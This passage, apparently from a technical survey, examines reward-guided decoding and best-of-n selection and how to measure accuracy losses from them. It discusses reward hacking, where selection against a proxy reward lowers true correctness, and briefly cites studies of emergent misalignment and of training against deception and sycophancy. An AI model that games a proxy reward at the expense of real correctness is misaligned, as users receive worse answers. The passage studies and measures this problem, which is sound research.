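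One of the sample responses in Khanov and colleagues' paper may be an example of this. A user asks what material to look for in a winter glove. Plain greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time, produces only a request for clarification. The guided response recommends leather, which is more helpful, but then continues with seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also" and calls the gloves durable three times. Each sentence adds praise that a helpfulness reward model might score highly. But greedy decoding often repeats itself without any reward, and the guided responses were on average less repetitive than the unguided ones, so this sample is weak evidence that the reward caused the repetition.

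### What ARGS and CARDS measured

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF prompts. They measured average reward with the same reward model that steered the text. They measured diversity by the share of short word sequences that don't repeat, and coherence by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

| Base model | Decoding | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
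| LLaMA-7B | Greedy | 3.98 | 0.567 | 0.426 |
| LLaMA-7B | ARGS | 5.03 | 0.611 | 0.456 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on preferred responses | Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on preferred responses | ARGS | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |

A rise in reward means slightly more here than it does for best-of-n, where the average proxy reward rises automatically with n. Here, a token that scores well when it is chosen can lead to a finished response that scores badly. This happened at high weights, where the average reward stopped rising and began to fall. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favours short-term reward over the whole response. The gain from 3.98 to 5.03 therefore shows that the fragment scores guided the text towards responses with higher final scores. It doesn't show that those responses were more accurate. The other two measures, diversity and coherence, don't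 show this either, because changing 31 dollars to 36 in an answer would hardly affect them.

Khanov and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the guided responses with greedy ones on 300 prompts, and the guided response won or tied 64.3% of the time. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't establish that ARGS won more often than it lost. They report no accuracy on any task with an answer key. They acknowledge that multi-step reasoning would be worth testing and leave it to future work.

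CARDS produced much larger increases in reward. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, Li and colleagues report the following averages, where the reward comes from the model that did the steering and GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10:

| Decoding | Reward | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 |

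Going from best-of-20 to CARDS added almost five points of reward but only 0.2 points to the GPT-4 rating. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and ratings near the top of a ten-point scale have less room to rise. Still, the earlier step from the base model to best-of-20 added half as much reward and raised the rating twice as much, which suggests that the later gains in reward improved the responses less.

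Li and colleagues also test what they call general utility, which they measure by diversity, coherence and AlpacaEval win rates. None of these measures uses an answer key, so a decoder could score well on all three even if the reward had made it worse at arithmetic.

### Rewards that learn from steps

Another way to deal with fragments is to train the reward on them. Geuter and colleagues distinguish outcome reward models, which score a complete response, from process reward models, which score a solution after each step. Their method, Guided Speculative Inference, uses a process reward model for mathematics and works one reasoning step at a time, where a step ends at a blank line:

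1. A small draft model proposes n versions of the next step.
2. The process reward model scores each one. The method adds (1/λ) × ln(base probability ÷ draft probability), which raises the score of steps that the base model would have been more likely to write than the draft model.
3. Soft best-of-n picks one of the steps using the corrected scores.
4. If the chosen step's score is below a threshold, the method discards all the drafts, draws n steps from the base model, and chooses among those by the reward alone.

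On five reasoning benchmarks, Geuter and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model, and in some settings than soft best-of-n with the base model. These comparisons show that the method uses a process reward efficiently, but not how much the reward improves accuracy over unguided decoding, because the methods being compared all use the reward.

GenARM, a token-level method, avoids scoring fragments in a different way. Its reward model is a language model trained on human preferences, and a response's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to the response's tokens. Because the reward has one term per token, the method never has to score an unfinished response as if it were complete.

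*TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept this form but trained the reward model on mathematics. Each training pair contains a valid and a wrong next step that follow the same correct beginning. *TARo* also replaced GenARM's fixed weight with a small network, the router, which sets the reward model's weight at each token. In the paper's analysis, the router gave the reward model most influence over words that organise a solution, such as "Step", "cases" and "compute", and least over words from the problem itself, such as "students" and "profit".

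The paper reports accuracy on MATH500 and on MedXpertQA, a set of clinical questions, and a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The rows for the fixed equal mix use GenARM's method with the paper's own mathematical reward, so they don't show how GenARM performs with its original preference reward.

| Base model | Decoding | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model alone | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
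| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model alone | 47.2 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed equal mix | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Base model alone | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Reward model alone | 24.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Fixed equal mix | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

Some of the 22.4-point gain with Llama comes from the reward model's own math ability rather than from guidance in the usual sense. The reward model started as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, and it solves 47.2% of the problems by itself. We would expect mixing a model that is weaker at math with a stronger one to help the weaker one. TARo gains 7.2 points over the better of the two models.

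The Qwen results are a better test of steering, because the reward model is much weaker than the base model. The fixed mix lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and TARo raised it by 4.0. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so either change could be due to chance. A majority vote over eight answers scored 56.4%, below the 60.8% for a single answer from the base model, although voting normally raises accuracy. The two runs may have used different settings, and if so, differences in settings could also explain other small gaps in the table.

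### Side effects of a mathematical reward

The reward was meant to improve mathematics, so the other two columns of the table are a check for side effects. Rai and colleagues say in their abstract that TARo also improves clinical reasoning and instruction following. With Llama, both scores rose, though the clinical score gained only 0.2 points. With Qwen, both fell, and the instruction-following win rate dropped by 12 points. The fixed mix lowered the win rate with both base models.

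Here a reward for mathematics seems to have made general answers worse, the reverse of the usual worry that a reward for pleasant answers damages mathematics. An evaluator who measured only MATH500 and saw 64.8% would have missed the drop. Part of it may come from the judge, which may score numbered derivations lower than ordinary prose.

The clinical results provide little evidence on whether guidance helps or hurts accuracy, because all eight scores are close to chance. They lie between 8.0% and 13.2%, and the sample questions in the prompt have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The prompt also includes a worked example whose reasoning is about the wrong patient, which may have lowered every score. A check for side effects needs a task on which the unguided model is clearly better than chance, since otherwise it has little accuracy to lose.

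Steering can also reduce accuracy on the target task. In one published example, the task was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The base model found the correct answer, 27, by trying small cases. With guidance, it chose a sound algebraic approach but then made a mistake. Rai and colleagues conclude that the guided model has no way to check its work and change its strategy.

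### When the guide is a small model

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested steering on a wider range of tasks, but with a small instruction-trained model as the guide instead of a reward. In NUDGING, which they use as a baseline, the base model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below 0.4, and the guide then supplies the token instead. Their results can't show how a reward would perform, but both kinds of steering choose the next token when only part of the text has been written.

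The table shows accuracy with and without guidance on 100 questions each from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, have had no instruction training, and the guides have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Base model | Guide | GSM8K, without → with | TruthfulQA, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 11% → 27% | 40% → 48% |
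| Llama | Gemma | 11% → 59% | 40% → 45% |
| Llama | Llama | 11% → 58% | 40% → 51% |
| Gemma | Qwen | 32% → 54% | 58% → 40% |
| Gemma | Llama | 32% → 67% | 58% → 47% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 32% → 66% | 58% → 43% |

Every pair improved on GSM8K. The instruction-trained versions of the same base models score 87% and 86%, so much of the gain may come from getting a base model to answer in the expected way rather than from better arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, all three guides raised Llama's accuracy and lowered Gemma's. With 100 questions, Gemma's 18-point loss under Qwen's guidance is too large to plausibly be chance, but its 11-point loss under Llama's could be. A wider test on six benchmarks, including the multiple-choice sets MMLU and ARC-Challenge, also produced both gains and losses. Qwen models guided by a smaller Qwen model did worse on every benchmark.

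Gan and colleagues also found that pairs in which the guide supplied more of the tokens tended to be less accurate, especially when it supplied more than about 20%. They attribute this to a chain reaction in which a mistake by the guide, such as writing a plus sign instead of a minus, makes the base model uncertain about what follows, which triggers the guide again. But the correlation could also arise because a base model is uncertain more often on tasks that are hard for it. Limiting the guide to 15% of the tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four pairs they tried, so frequent guidance seems to be a symptom of low accuracy rather than its cause.

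The paper's own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions instead of relying on the guide alone. With three representative model pairs on full test sets, it matched NUDGING or improved on it by at most two points, within the margins of error. The accuracy figures also need checking, because one of the paper's tables gives 29% on the full GSM8K test for Llama guided by Qwen at the default settings, and another gives 12%.

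### Preference rewards and correctness rewards compared

These results support only a limited comparison. Rewards trained on the correctness of steps can raise accuracy on mathematics, and the gain is clear when the reward model is itself good at mathematics. The evaluations of ARGS and CARDS, which use rewards trained on preferences, did not measure accuracy on mathematics, so they provide no evidence of a gain or a loss.

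The pens example gives a reason to expect that correctness rewards are safer for accuracy, but no experiment here changes only the type of reward. The studies also differ in their base models, steering rules and tasks. In the TARo experiments, the fixed mix uses the same mathematical reward as TARo, so it tests the weighting and not the training data. A direct test would train two GenARM-style rewards of the same size, one on general preferences and one on mathematical steps, and use each to steer the same base model on the same problems.

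The best-of-n results can't fill the gap, because a reward model that ranks finished answers well may not give useful scores to half-written ones. Preference-trained reward models often did well at choosing among finished mathematics answers. Li and colleagues say decoding-time alignment retains the pretrained model's general utility. For steering with a preference reward, that claim rests on judges' ratings and statistics of the text. The natural way to test it would be to check whether steering changes accuracy on mathematics or code.

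## How can a real loss of accuracy be told from a measurement artefact?

If accuracy falls as n grows, the reward model may be ranking wrong answers above correct ones. But the same curve can appear by chance, or because the marking rule misses correct answers or the code passes responses to the reward model in the wrong format. An evaluator can rule out most of these causes by deciding on the procedure before seeing any results and saving enough detail to check the results afterwards.

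### One pool, marked once

For best-of-n, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings, the length limit and the parser, which is the code that extracts a final answer from a response.
2. Draw K responses to each prompt, where K is at least the largest n of interest. Save each response with the reason it ended.
3. Mark every response once. If it fails, record how.
4. Score every response once with the reward model, and record any missing scores. Gui and colleagues, for instance, report leaving out 31 rows in which Nemotron-4-340B had not returned a number.
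5. Compute accuracy at every n from the saved marks and scores.

The accuracy at every n is computed from the same responses, so only the selection changes along the curve. The estimator given earlier for pools of 32 is the share of all possible sets of n responses in which the highest-scoring response is correct. It works for any pool size K if K replaces 32.

Six responses to one question, ordered from lowest to highest score, might be wrong, wrong, correct, correct, correct and wrong. They form 15 pairs. The response at rank 3 has the higher score in two pairs, the one at rank 4 in three and the one at rank 5 in four, so best-of-2 is correct in 9 of the 15 pairs, or 60%. The table shows the whole curve and three baselines from the same pool, assuming that the correct responses all give the same answer and the wrong ones all give different answers.

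| n | Best-of-n | Random choice | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Random choice ignores the scores, so its expected accuracy is the same at every n. If it drifts with n, the code has a bug. A fourth baseline is a single response generated with the settings the developer would normally use. Its accuracy can differ from that of random choice, because developers often sample a pool at a higher temperature than they use for a single answer. Best-of-n could then beat random choice and still do worse than this fourth baseline.

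Majority vote returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. If best-of-n can't beat it, the reward model adds little on that task. In free-form code generation, two samples are rarely identical, so the vote works mainly when answers are numbers or option letters.

The oracle picks a correct answer whenever there is one, so its accuracy is the upper limit for best-of-n. If m of the K responses are correct, that accuracy is 1 − C(K − m, n)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The oracle can be misleading on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of producing the correct letter at least once in 16 draws.

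The subsets must be drawn without replacement. With replacement, six draws from the six responses would miss the top-ranked one a third of the time, and the best-of-6 estimate in the example would be 33% instead of 0%. The estimator is unbiased for every n up to K, but it is noisiest at n = K, where each prompt has only one subset and is scored as either right or wrong.

Tied scores also need a rule, because if the code always takes the first of several tied responses, the order of the file affects the result. Gui and colleagues give each tied response the average accuracy of its tied group, which is what random tie-breaking would produce on average. For the median pairing of reward model and task, 73% of PPE prompts had a tie somewhere in the ranking, but only 7% had one at the boundary of the top four. The six negative tails on code stayed negative under 200 random orderings of the tied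 responses.

The accuracy curve can't change direction more often than the calibration curve. So if accuracy rises and then falls as n increases, accuracy should also fall near the top of the ranking. If it doesn't, a bug in the code probably caused the drop at large n.

Reward-guided decoding produces new text at each guidance strength, so the evaluator can't reuse one pool of responses and has to generate several per prompt at every strength, with the same prompts and length limit throughout. The baseline should come from the same code with the reward's weight set to zero, since a separate program may format the prompt or end the response differently.

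### Correct answers that the parser misses

Yu and colleagues asked their base model to solve each GSM8K problem step by step and end with the final number after four hash signs. The wrong answer to the laundry problem, which the reward model ranked first of 1,000, lacks this final line, while the correct answer to the problem about hamsters and guinea pigs, ranked 976th, includes it.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, which they call caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, and caution subtracts that prediction error from the response's score. With caution, the laundry answer dropped to 996th and the correct answer to the other problem rose to first. They say that the method favours responses in the required format.

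The paper includes two more such contrasts, one about interest on a loan and one about counting birds. In all three, the high-scoring response is wrong and lacks the hash signs, while the low-scoring one is correct and has them. The wrong responses arrive at 50, 105 and 64.29 instead of 100, 106 and 40, so any reasonable parser would reject them. The reward model therefore gave high scores to real mistakes, but the examples can't show whether the mistakes or the missing hash signs account for most of the measured loss.

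Whether a loss of accuracy is real or a measurement artefact depends on how the evaluation extracted answers. Yu and colleagues define a response as correct if and only if it gives the correct answer, and their experimental settings list the temperature and token limits but no extraction rule. One of their remarks suggests that the rule was strict. They explain that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, though not all in the specified format, and that using caution without the reward would at least filter out the badly formatted ones. This filtering would hardly raise accuracy if the parser already accepted those responses.

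A strict parser can also fail on responses that follow the instructions. The prompt shows the required line with a placeholder in curly brackets, and the correct answer to the loan problem has the same brackets around its number. A parser that looks for a digit directly after the hash signs would count this answer as wrong.

The scores on the other two tasks are more doubtful. Even at the best n, accuracy was only 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. In the TARo experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of about the same size, solved 60.8% of MATH-500 problems without guidance. The comparison is rough because Qwen models are strong at mathematics and may have been trained on some of the problems, but a gap this large suggests that the scoring missed many correct answers.

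On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by familiarity alone gave 22.1% accuracy at n = 512, while selecting by reward gave 1.7%. The familiarity network had trained only on grade-school mathematics, so it could detect a familiar layout but probably not a correct answer to a task from another domain. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model follows superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than its training data, though both explanations could be true.

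The results therefore show that best-of-n lowered the score under this prompt and marking rule, but not how much worse the reasoning became. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K, so the parser could read most of the answers, and the fall there is the most likely of the three to be a real loss of correctness. Even so, separating wrong numbers from missing answer lines in that 7.7-point fall would require the saved responses.

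A looser parser doesn't remove the problem. A common rule that takes the last number in the response would extract 7 instead of 25 from "25 pencils are left, so 7 boxes were enough". If a reward model gives higher scores to friendly closing lines, best-of-n will select more responses like this, and a parser error will look like reward hacking.

### Counting each kind of failure

An evaluator who saves the failures by kind can separate these cases. The table shows two ways in which measured accuracy could fall from 72% to 64% (the numbers are invented):

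| What the selected responses contain | n = 1 | n = 64, answers in a different form | n = 64, worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, parser reads it | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Correct answer, parser misses it | 4% | 15% | 4% |
| Wrong answer | 16% | 13% | 26% |
| Cut off before an answer | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The share of responses with a correct answer rises from 76% to 79% in the middle column and falls to 68% in the last column. The evaluator needs a second, looser parser to fill in the second row. A person should also read a sample of the responses on which the two parsers disagree.

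Whether the 15% counts as a real loss depends on how the responses are used. A missing answer line is a failure if software has to read that line, but it makes no difference to a student who reads the whole response.

Truncation, where a response reaches the length limit before it gives an answer, should have its own row because selection can affect it. Yu and colleagues allowed 500 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on the harder tasks to avoid cutting responses short. A reward model that favours long working will select more responses close to the limit. If the share of truncated responses rises with n, the evaluator should raise the limit and generate a new pool. Reward-guided decoding can also cause truncation when it produces repetitive text.

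The headline accuracy should include every prompt in the denominator, with the number of unreadable responses listed beside it. Computing accuracy only on readable responses can mislead because the share dropped may change with n. In the invented table, this method would give 82% at n = 1 and 83% in the middle column, which happens to lead to the right conclusion, but it would also hide a decoder that stops answering hard questions.

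The same problem arises with fine-tuned models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark for harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of a fine-tuning dataset. It uses LLM judges to score free-form responses and records refusals, incoherent responses and unreadable verdicts separately. The share of coherent responses fell for all eight models tested. For Qwen3-8B it fell by 26.5 points, while the average score on three benchmarks with fixed marking rules rose by one point. A model can therefore score well on such benchmarks while giving many more incoherent answers elsewhere. EMERGE leaves incoherent responses out of its behaviour scores, and Domingues and colleagues warn that the coherent ones that remain may be a skewed subset.

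### The text that reaches the reward model

An evaluator can mark every response correctly and still measure a false decline, if the reward model receives its input in the wrong form. The clearest case is the 6.0-point fall on MATH-500, between n = 4 and n = 256, when Tulu-3 8B saw answers without questions. The table adds to the earlier results how the top-ranked 1% of answers differed from the others:

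| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Correct answer ranked above wrong one | Accuracy of the top 1%, compared with average | Boxed answers in the top 1%, compared with the rest | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | +8.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | −2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | +6.7 points | 0.8 points |
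| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | +2.4 points | 1.0 points |

All four rows use the same 256 answers per problem, so the differences can't come from generation. The chat template, the layout that separates the user's text from the assistant's, is still the main confound because it changed only in the answer-only condition.

But the experiment doesn't quite prove that the template caused the failure, because it lacks a condition with the real question present and the layout wrong, such as question and answer together in the user's message. A fall in accuracy there would show that the layout alone is enough to cause the failure. The layout also doesn't harm every reward model. Skywork's Qwen3-4B model received answers in the same abnormal form, still ranked 80% of pairs correctly, and showed no fall up to n = 256. On GSM8K, Tulu-3 8B lost only 0.2 points with answers alone,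 well within chance.

The fourth column of the table suggests that answer format also contributed. The marking rule in this study reads only boxed answers, so a response without a box counts as wrong whether the model omitted the box or ran out of space. In the failing condition, the top-ranked answers were 2.6 points less likely to contain a box and 3.1 points less likely to be correct. Format could therefore explain a good part of the fall, and also part of the gain in the normal condition, where the top answers had a box more often. Gui and colleagues treat these features as descriptive, and many unboxed answers may have been wrong anyway. Marking the saved answers again with a looser parser would show how much of either difference remains.

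A few quick checks catch most faults of this kind. The evaluator can print the exact text that the reward model receives for several responses and compare it with the format in the model's documentation. Long responses need particular attention, because a length limit in the scoring code may cut off the final answer before the reward model scores it. The reward model should then score obviously right answers above obviously wrong ones in a small test set.

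### How many questions it takes

Suppose a check uses 500 questions and accuracy is near 80%. The standard error of one accuracy figure is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. If two methods answered separate sets of 500 questions, the 95% margin for the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 5.0 points

Evaluators can usually do better, because both methods answer the same questions. Only the questions on which exactly one method is right affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions and the true difference is small, the paired margin is about

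1.96 × √(d/500)

With d = 10%, the paired margin is 2.8 points. Suppose the base model gets 400 questions right, and guidance then corrects 16 of its mistakes but makes 34 of its correct answers wrong. Accuracy falls by 3.6 points. This loss would be inconclusive under the unpaired margin, but the paired interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.4 points, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps only if the two sets of results tend to be correct on the same questions. If every question had the same 80% chance of a right answer, two independent runs of the same model would disagree on 32% of them, and the paired margin would be 5.0 points again. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the disagreement. Comparisons along a best-of-n curve are more precise still because every n draws on the same pool of responses, and averaging over subsets removes some of the random variation at small n. Sampling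 several responses per question has a similar effect for steered decoding.

The next table gives the approximate number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5% level:

| True loss | Separate questions | Same questions, 20% changed | Same questions, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 630 | 310 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 15,700 | 7,900 |

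MATH-500 is large enough to detect a 5-point loss but not a 2-point one. The full GSM8K test, with 1,319 questions, can detect a loss of about 2.4 points if 10% of the answers change. Finding no significant loss on 200 questions rules out only a large drop in accuracy.

More responses per problem can't replace more problems. A pool of 20,000 responses gives a very precise estimate of accuracy on the problems tested, but other problems of the same kind might give a different result. The uncertainty should therefore be estimated by resampling the problems, each with its whole pool of responses, which is how Gui and colleagues compute their intervals.

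### Picking the peak after seeing the curve

The margins above assume that the evaluator chose the comparison in advance, such as n = 4 against n = 256. But evaluators usually plot the whole curve, find its highest point and measure the fall from there to the end. The winner's curse applies to this choice too, so the fall looks larger and more certain than it is.

Suppose true accuracy is the same at ten values of n, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten measurements will exceed the true accuracy by 1.5 points on average. An ordinary 95% interval for the fall from the highest point to the last one will show a false decline about 13% of the time, not the intended 2.5%. Measurements from a shared pool are strongly correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

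A simultaneous interval corrects for the search. One way to build it is the max-t method, which Gui and colleagues use:

1. Resample the prompts many times, and recompute the fall from every candidate n to the largest n.
2. In each resample, express how far each fall moved from its original estimate in units of its standard error, and keep the largest movement.
3. Take the value that 95% of these largest movements stay below, and use it in place of 1.96.

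The multiplier would be close to 2.8 for nine independent comparisons, and it lies between 1.96 and 2.8 for correlated ones. The resulting interval remains valid whichever peak the evaluator picks.

The correction can change a conclusion. When Gui and colleagues paired answers with the wrong questions, the Skywork Qwen3-4B model's accuracy peaked at n = 8 and then fell by 2.3 points. The simultaneous interval for that fall, −0.3 to 4.8, includes zero, but an ordinary interval might well have excluded it. The 6.0-point fall with Tulu-3 8B is still clearly above zero after the correction, with a lower limit of 3.2.

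In their simulations, apparent peaks also arise where there is no true peak. With Laplace errors, theory rules out a true peak followed by a fall. Yet even with 20,000 simulated candidate sets per setting, some measured curves peaked before the end. The simultaneous intervals correctly showed that these falls were inconclusive.

An evaluator can avoid the correction by finding the peak on half of the prompts and measuring the fall on the other half. This is simpler but halves the number of prompts in the test. Neither approach corrects for trying many reward models or tasks. Among 65 flat curves, each with a 2.5% chance of a false decline, one or two would appear to fall, so a study of that size also needs a correction across curves.

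### Two capability gates from fine-tuning research

Researchers who fine-tune a model for one purpose need to know whether it kept its general ability, much as evaluators do when they check a decoder for side effects. Two studies from 2026 use accuracy with explicit thresholds to test this.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against problems such as deception and sycophancy. They tested every model on the same sample of 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's interval.

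This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, each interval extends 6.4 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the accuracies differ by more than 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

Every method passed, even though one reported method lost 10.0 points on GSM8K and IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. If each IFEval score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure is only a rough guide because the runs shared prompts and some base models, but the pattern looks like a real side effect.

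A paired test on the same answers would have been much more sensitive. Even if 30% of the answers had changed, its margin of error would have been 7.6 points, which is smaller than the GSM8K loss and each of those five IFEval losses.

Chen and colleagues' scoring rules also need some adjustment before they can test a decoder. For MMLU, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D as its first token. The model never writes a response, so best-of-n would have nothing to select from and steering could affect only one token. A test of a decoding method has to score generated answers, as their GSM8K rule does by taking the last number in the response after a full chain of working. They kept the working because these small models do very badly when they have to answer at once, which would leave little accuracy to lose.

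In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly confounded if the average score on GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises. Averaged over 13 fine-tuning datasets, the drop exceeded 5 points for two of the eight models, Ministral-3-14B (6.7) and Gemma-3-4B (5.9). Ministral-3-14B also showed the largest rise in misaligned behaviour, so part of that rise may reflect lost ability.

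The flag is a warning about how to interpret misalignment scores, and it would be a weak safeguard for a decoder. It averages three benchmarks, so GSM8K accuracy could fall by 15 points without triggering it if the other two were unchanged. A decoder check should report each benchmark separately and treat a loss of accuracy as a problem whatever happens to the other scores.

Both designs also let a method pass when there is little evidence. In the gate of Chen and colleagues, fewer questions widen the interval, which makes passing easier. In a non-inferiority test, fewer questions make passing harder. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and passes the method only if the interval rules out anything worse. With a limit of 3 points and 10% of answers changed, a method that shows no loss still fails on 200 questions, because the margin of error is 4.4 points. With 1,319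 questions the margin of error is 1.7 points, so a method can pass with a measured loss of up to 1.3 points.

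## Can accuracy measurements set the strength of guidance?

An evaluator who has measured accuracy at every n can also use the results to choose n. This works best when the method will later be used on similar questions. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from best-of-n and its variants. Other methods are meant to keep a large n from lowering accuracy without using correct answers, but most have their own setting to choose.

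### Finding the peak from marked answers

Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the hacking threshold from a calibration sample of responses with known true rewards:

1. Score each response with the reward model and record its true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its score quantile u.
3. Find the strength at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. For best-of-n, round it to a whole number.

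For best-of-n, the slope is zero when

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor after Q(u) is the rate at which the winner's density changes as n grows. It is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so a slightly larger n shifts winners from below that quantile to above it. The quantile is 0.72 at n = 3 and 0.98 at n = 64. Accuracy stops rising when the winners gained above the quantile are no more accurate than those lost below it.

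In the earlier worked example, the condition holds at n = 3.26, which rounds to 3, where accuracy peaked.

For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true reward and score quantile are uncorrelated among the returned responses. If the higher-ranked of these were still correct more often, a larger λ would help. HedgeTune applies λ to quantiles rather than raw scores, so the choice of λ doesn't depend on the reward model's scale.

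Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. With μ = 3, it generates four responses on average and only one response 5% of the time. μ can vary smoothly, unlike n, which has to be a whole number. When the reward is the score quantile, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exact solution's at the same expected reward. Being this close to the exact solution doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the exact solution is also optimized for the proxy reward. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as μ grew, so μ needs tuning too.

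The researchers tested HedgeTune on the artificially distorted proxy described earlier, and it found the peaks for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. A second experiment used small reward models of 44 million parameters trained to imitate a larger one, AlpacaRM, whose score served as the true reward. Each prompt had 12,600 responses, and the researchers describe finding good settings by an ordinary search over values rather than with HedgeTune. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the search found a best n and a best μ, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak value without the later decline. Where following the proxy always lowered the true reward, the best λ was zero. Neither experiment used answers marked right or wrong, so they don't show how much accuracy HedgeTune would save.

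The slope can also be zero at a minimum. If accuracy falls and then rises, solving for zero slope gives the worst n, so an evaluator should check the whole curve before accepting the answer. With a pool of marked responses, the exact estimator already gives accuracy at every n, so solving for the slope adds little for best-of-n. Solving for it is more useful for λ and μ, which can take any value.

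The location of the peak also matters little when the curve is nearly flat, as in the longer mathematics study with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because every response takes computation, the sensible choice is the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the best.

### A cap tested on the other half

Gui and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the PPE pools. For each pairing of reward model and task, they split the prompts in half. If the four top-ranked responses in one half were less accurate than the average response, they used that half's accuracy curve to choose a cap on n. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured the effect of the decision on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped.

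| Change in accuracy compared with best-of-32 | All 65 pairings | The six with a negative tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | +0.85 points (0.19 to 1.68) | +9.2 points |
| Soft best-of-n, applied to ranks | +0.68 points (−0.03 to 1.56) | +9.2 points |

The six bad pairings account for essentially all of the cap's average gain, because their mean gain of 9.24 points, spread over all 65 pairings, comes to 0.85. The cap recovered nearly all of the 9.3 points that those six had lost on average between their best n and n = 32. For four of them the best n was 1, so the right cap switches the reward model off for that task, and replacing the reward model might improve accuracy more.

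Soft best-of-n did equally well on the six and, judging from the figures, lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59. The overall difference of 0.17 points between the two methods could be due to chance. But a cap of 1 or 2 saves most of the computation, while soft best-of-n still generates all 32 responses.

A developer may not need the tail measure to know where a cap will help, because ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. For nine of the 130 halves, the cap chosen on that half gave a statistically supported gain on the other half. Eight of these were on MBPP+ and one was on GPQA. Gui and colleagues compared how well different measures predicted these nine cases, using the AUC, which is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen case where the cap helped as riskier than one where it didn't. The tail measure had an AUC of 0.983. Ordinary ranking accuracy,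 the share of pairs in which the reward model puts the correct response first, had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. A measure of how far the top scores spread out, which needs no marked answers, had an AUC of only 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

So ranking accuracy measured on the task gives most of the warning, but you need the accuracy curve to see which n is safe.

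### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues proposed InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that separates the number of draws from the control of over-optimisation. It replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster when a few responses become far more likely than they were under the base model. A setting β controls the size of the penalty:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
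2. Find the cut-off c at which the weights max(0, (r − c)/β) average 1.
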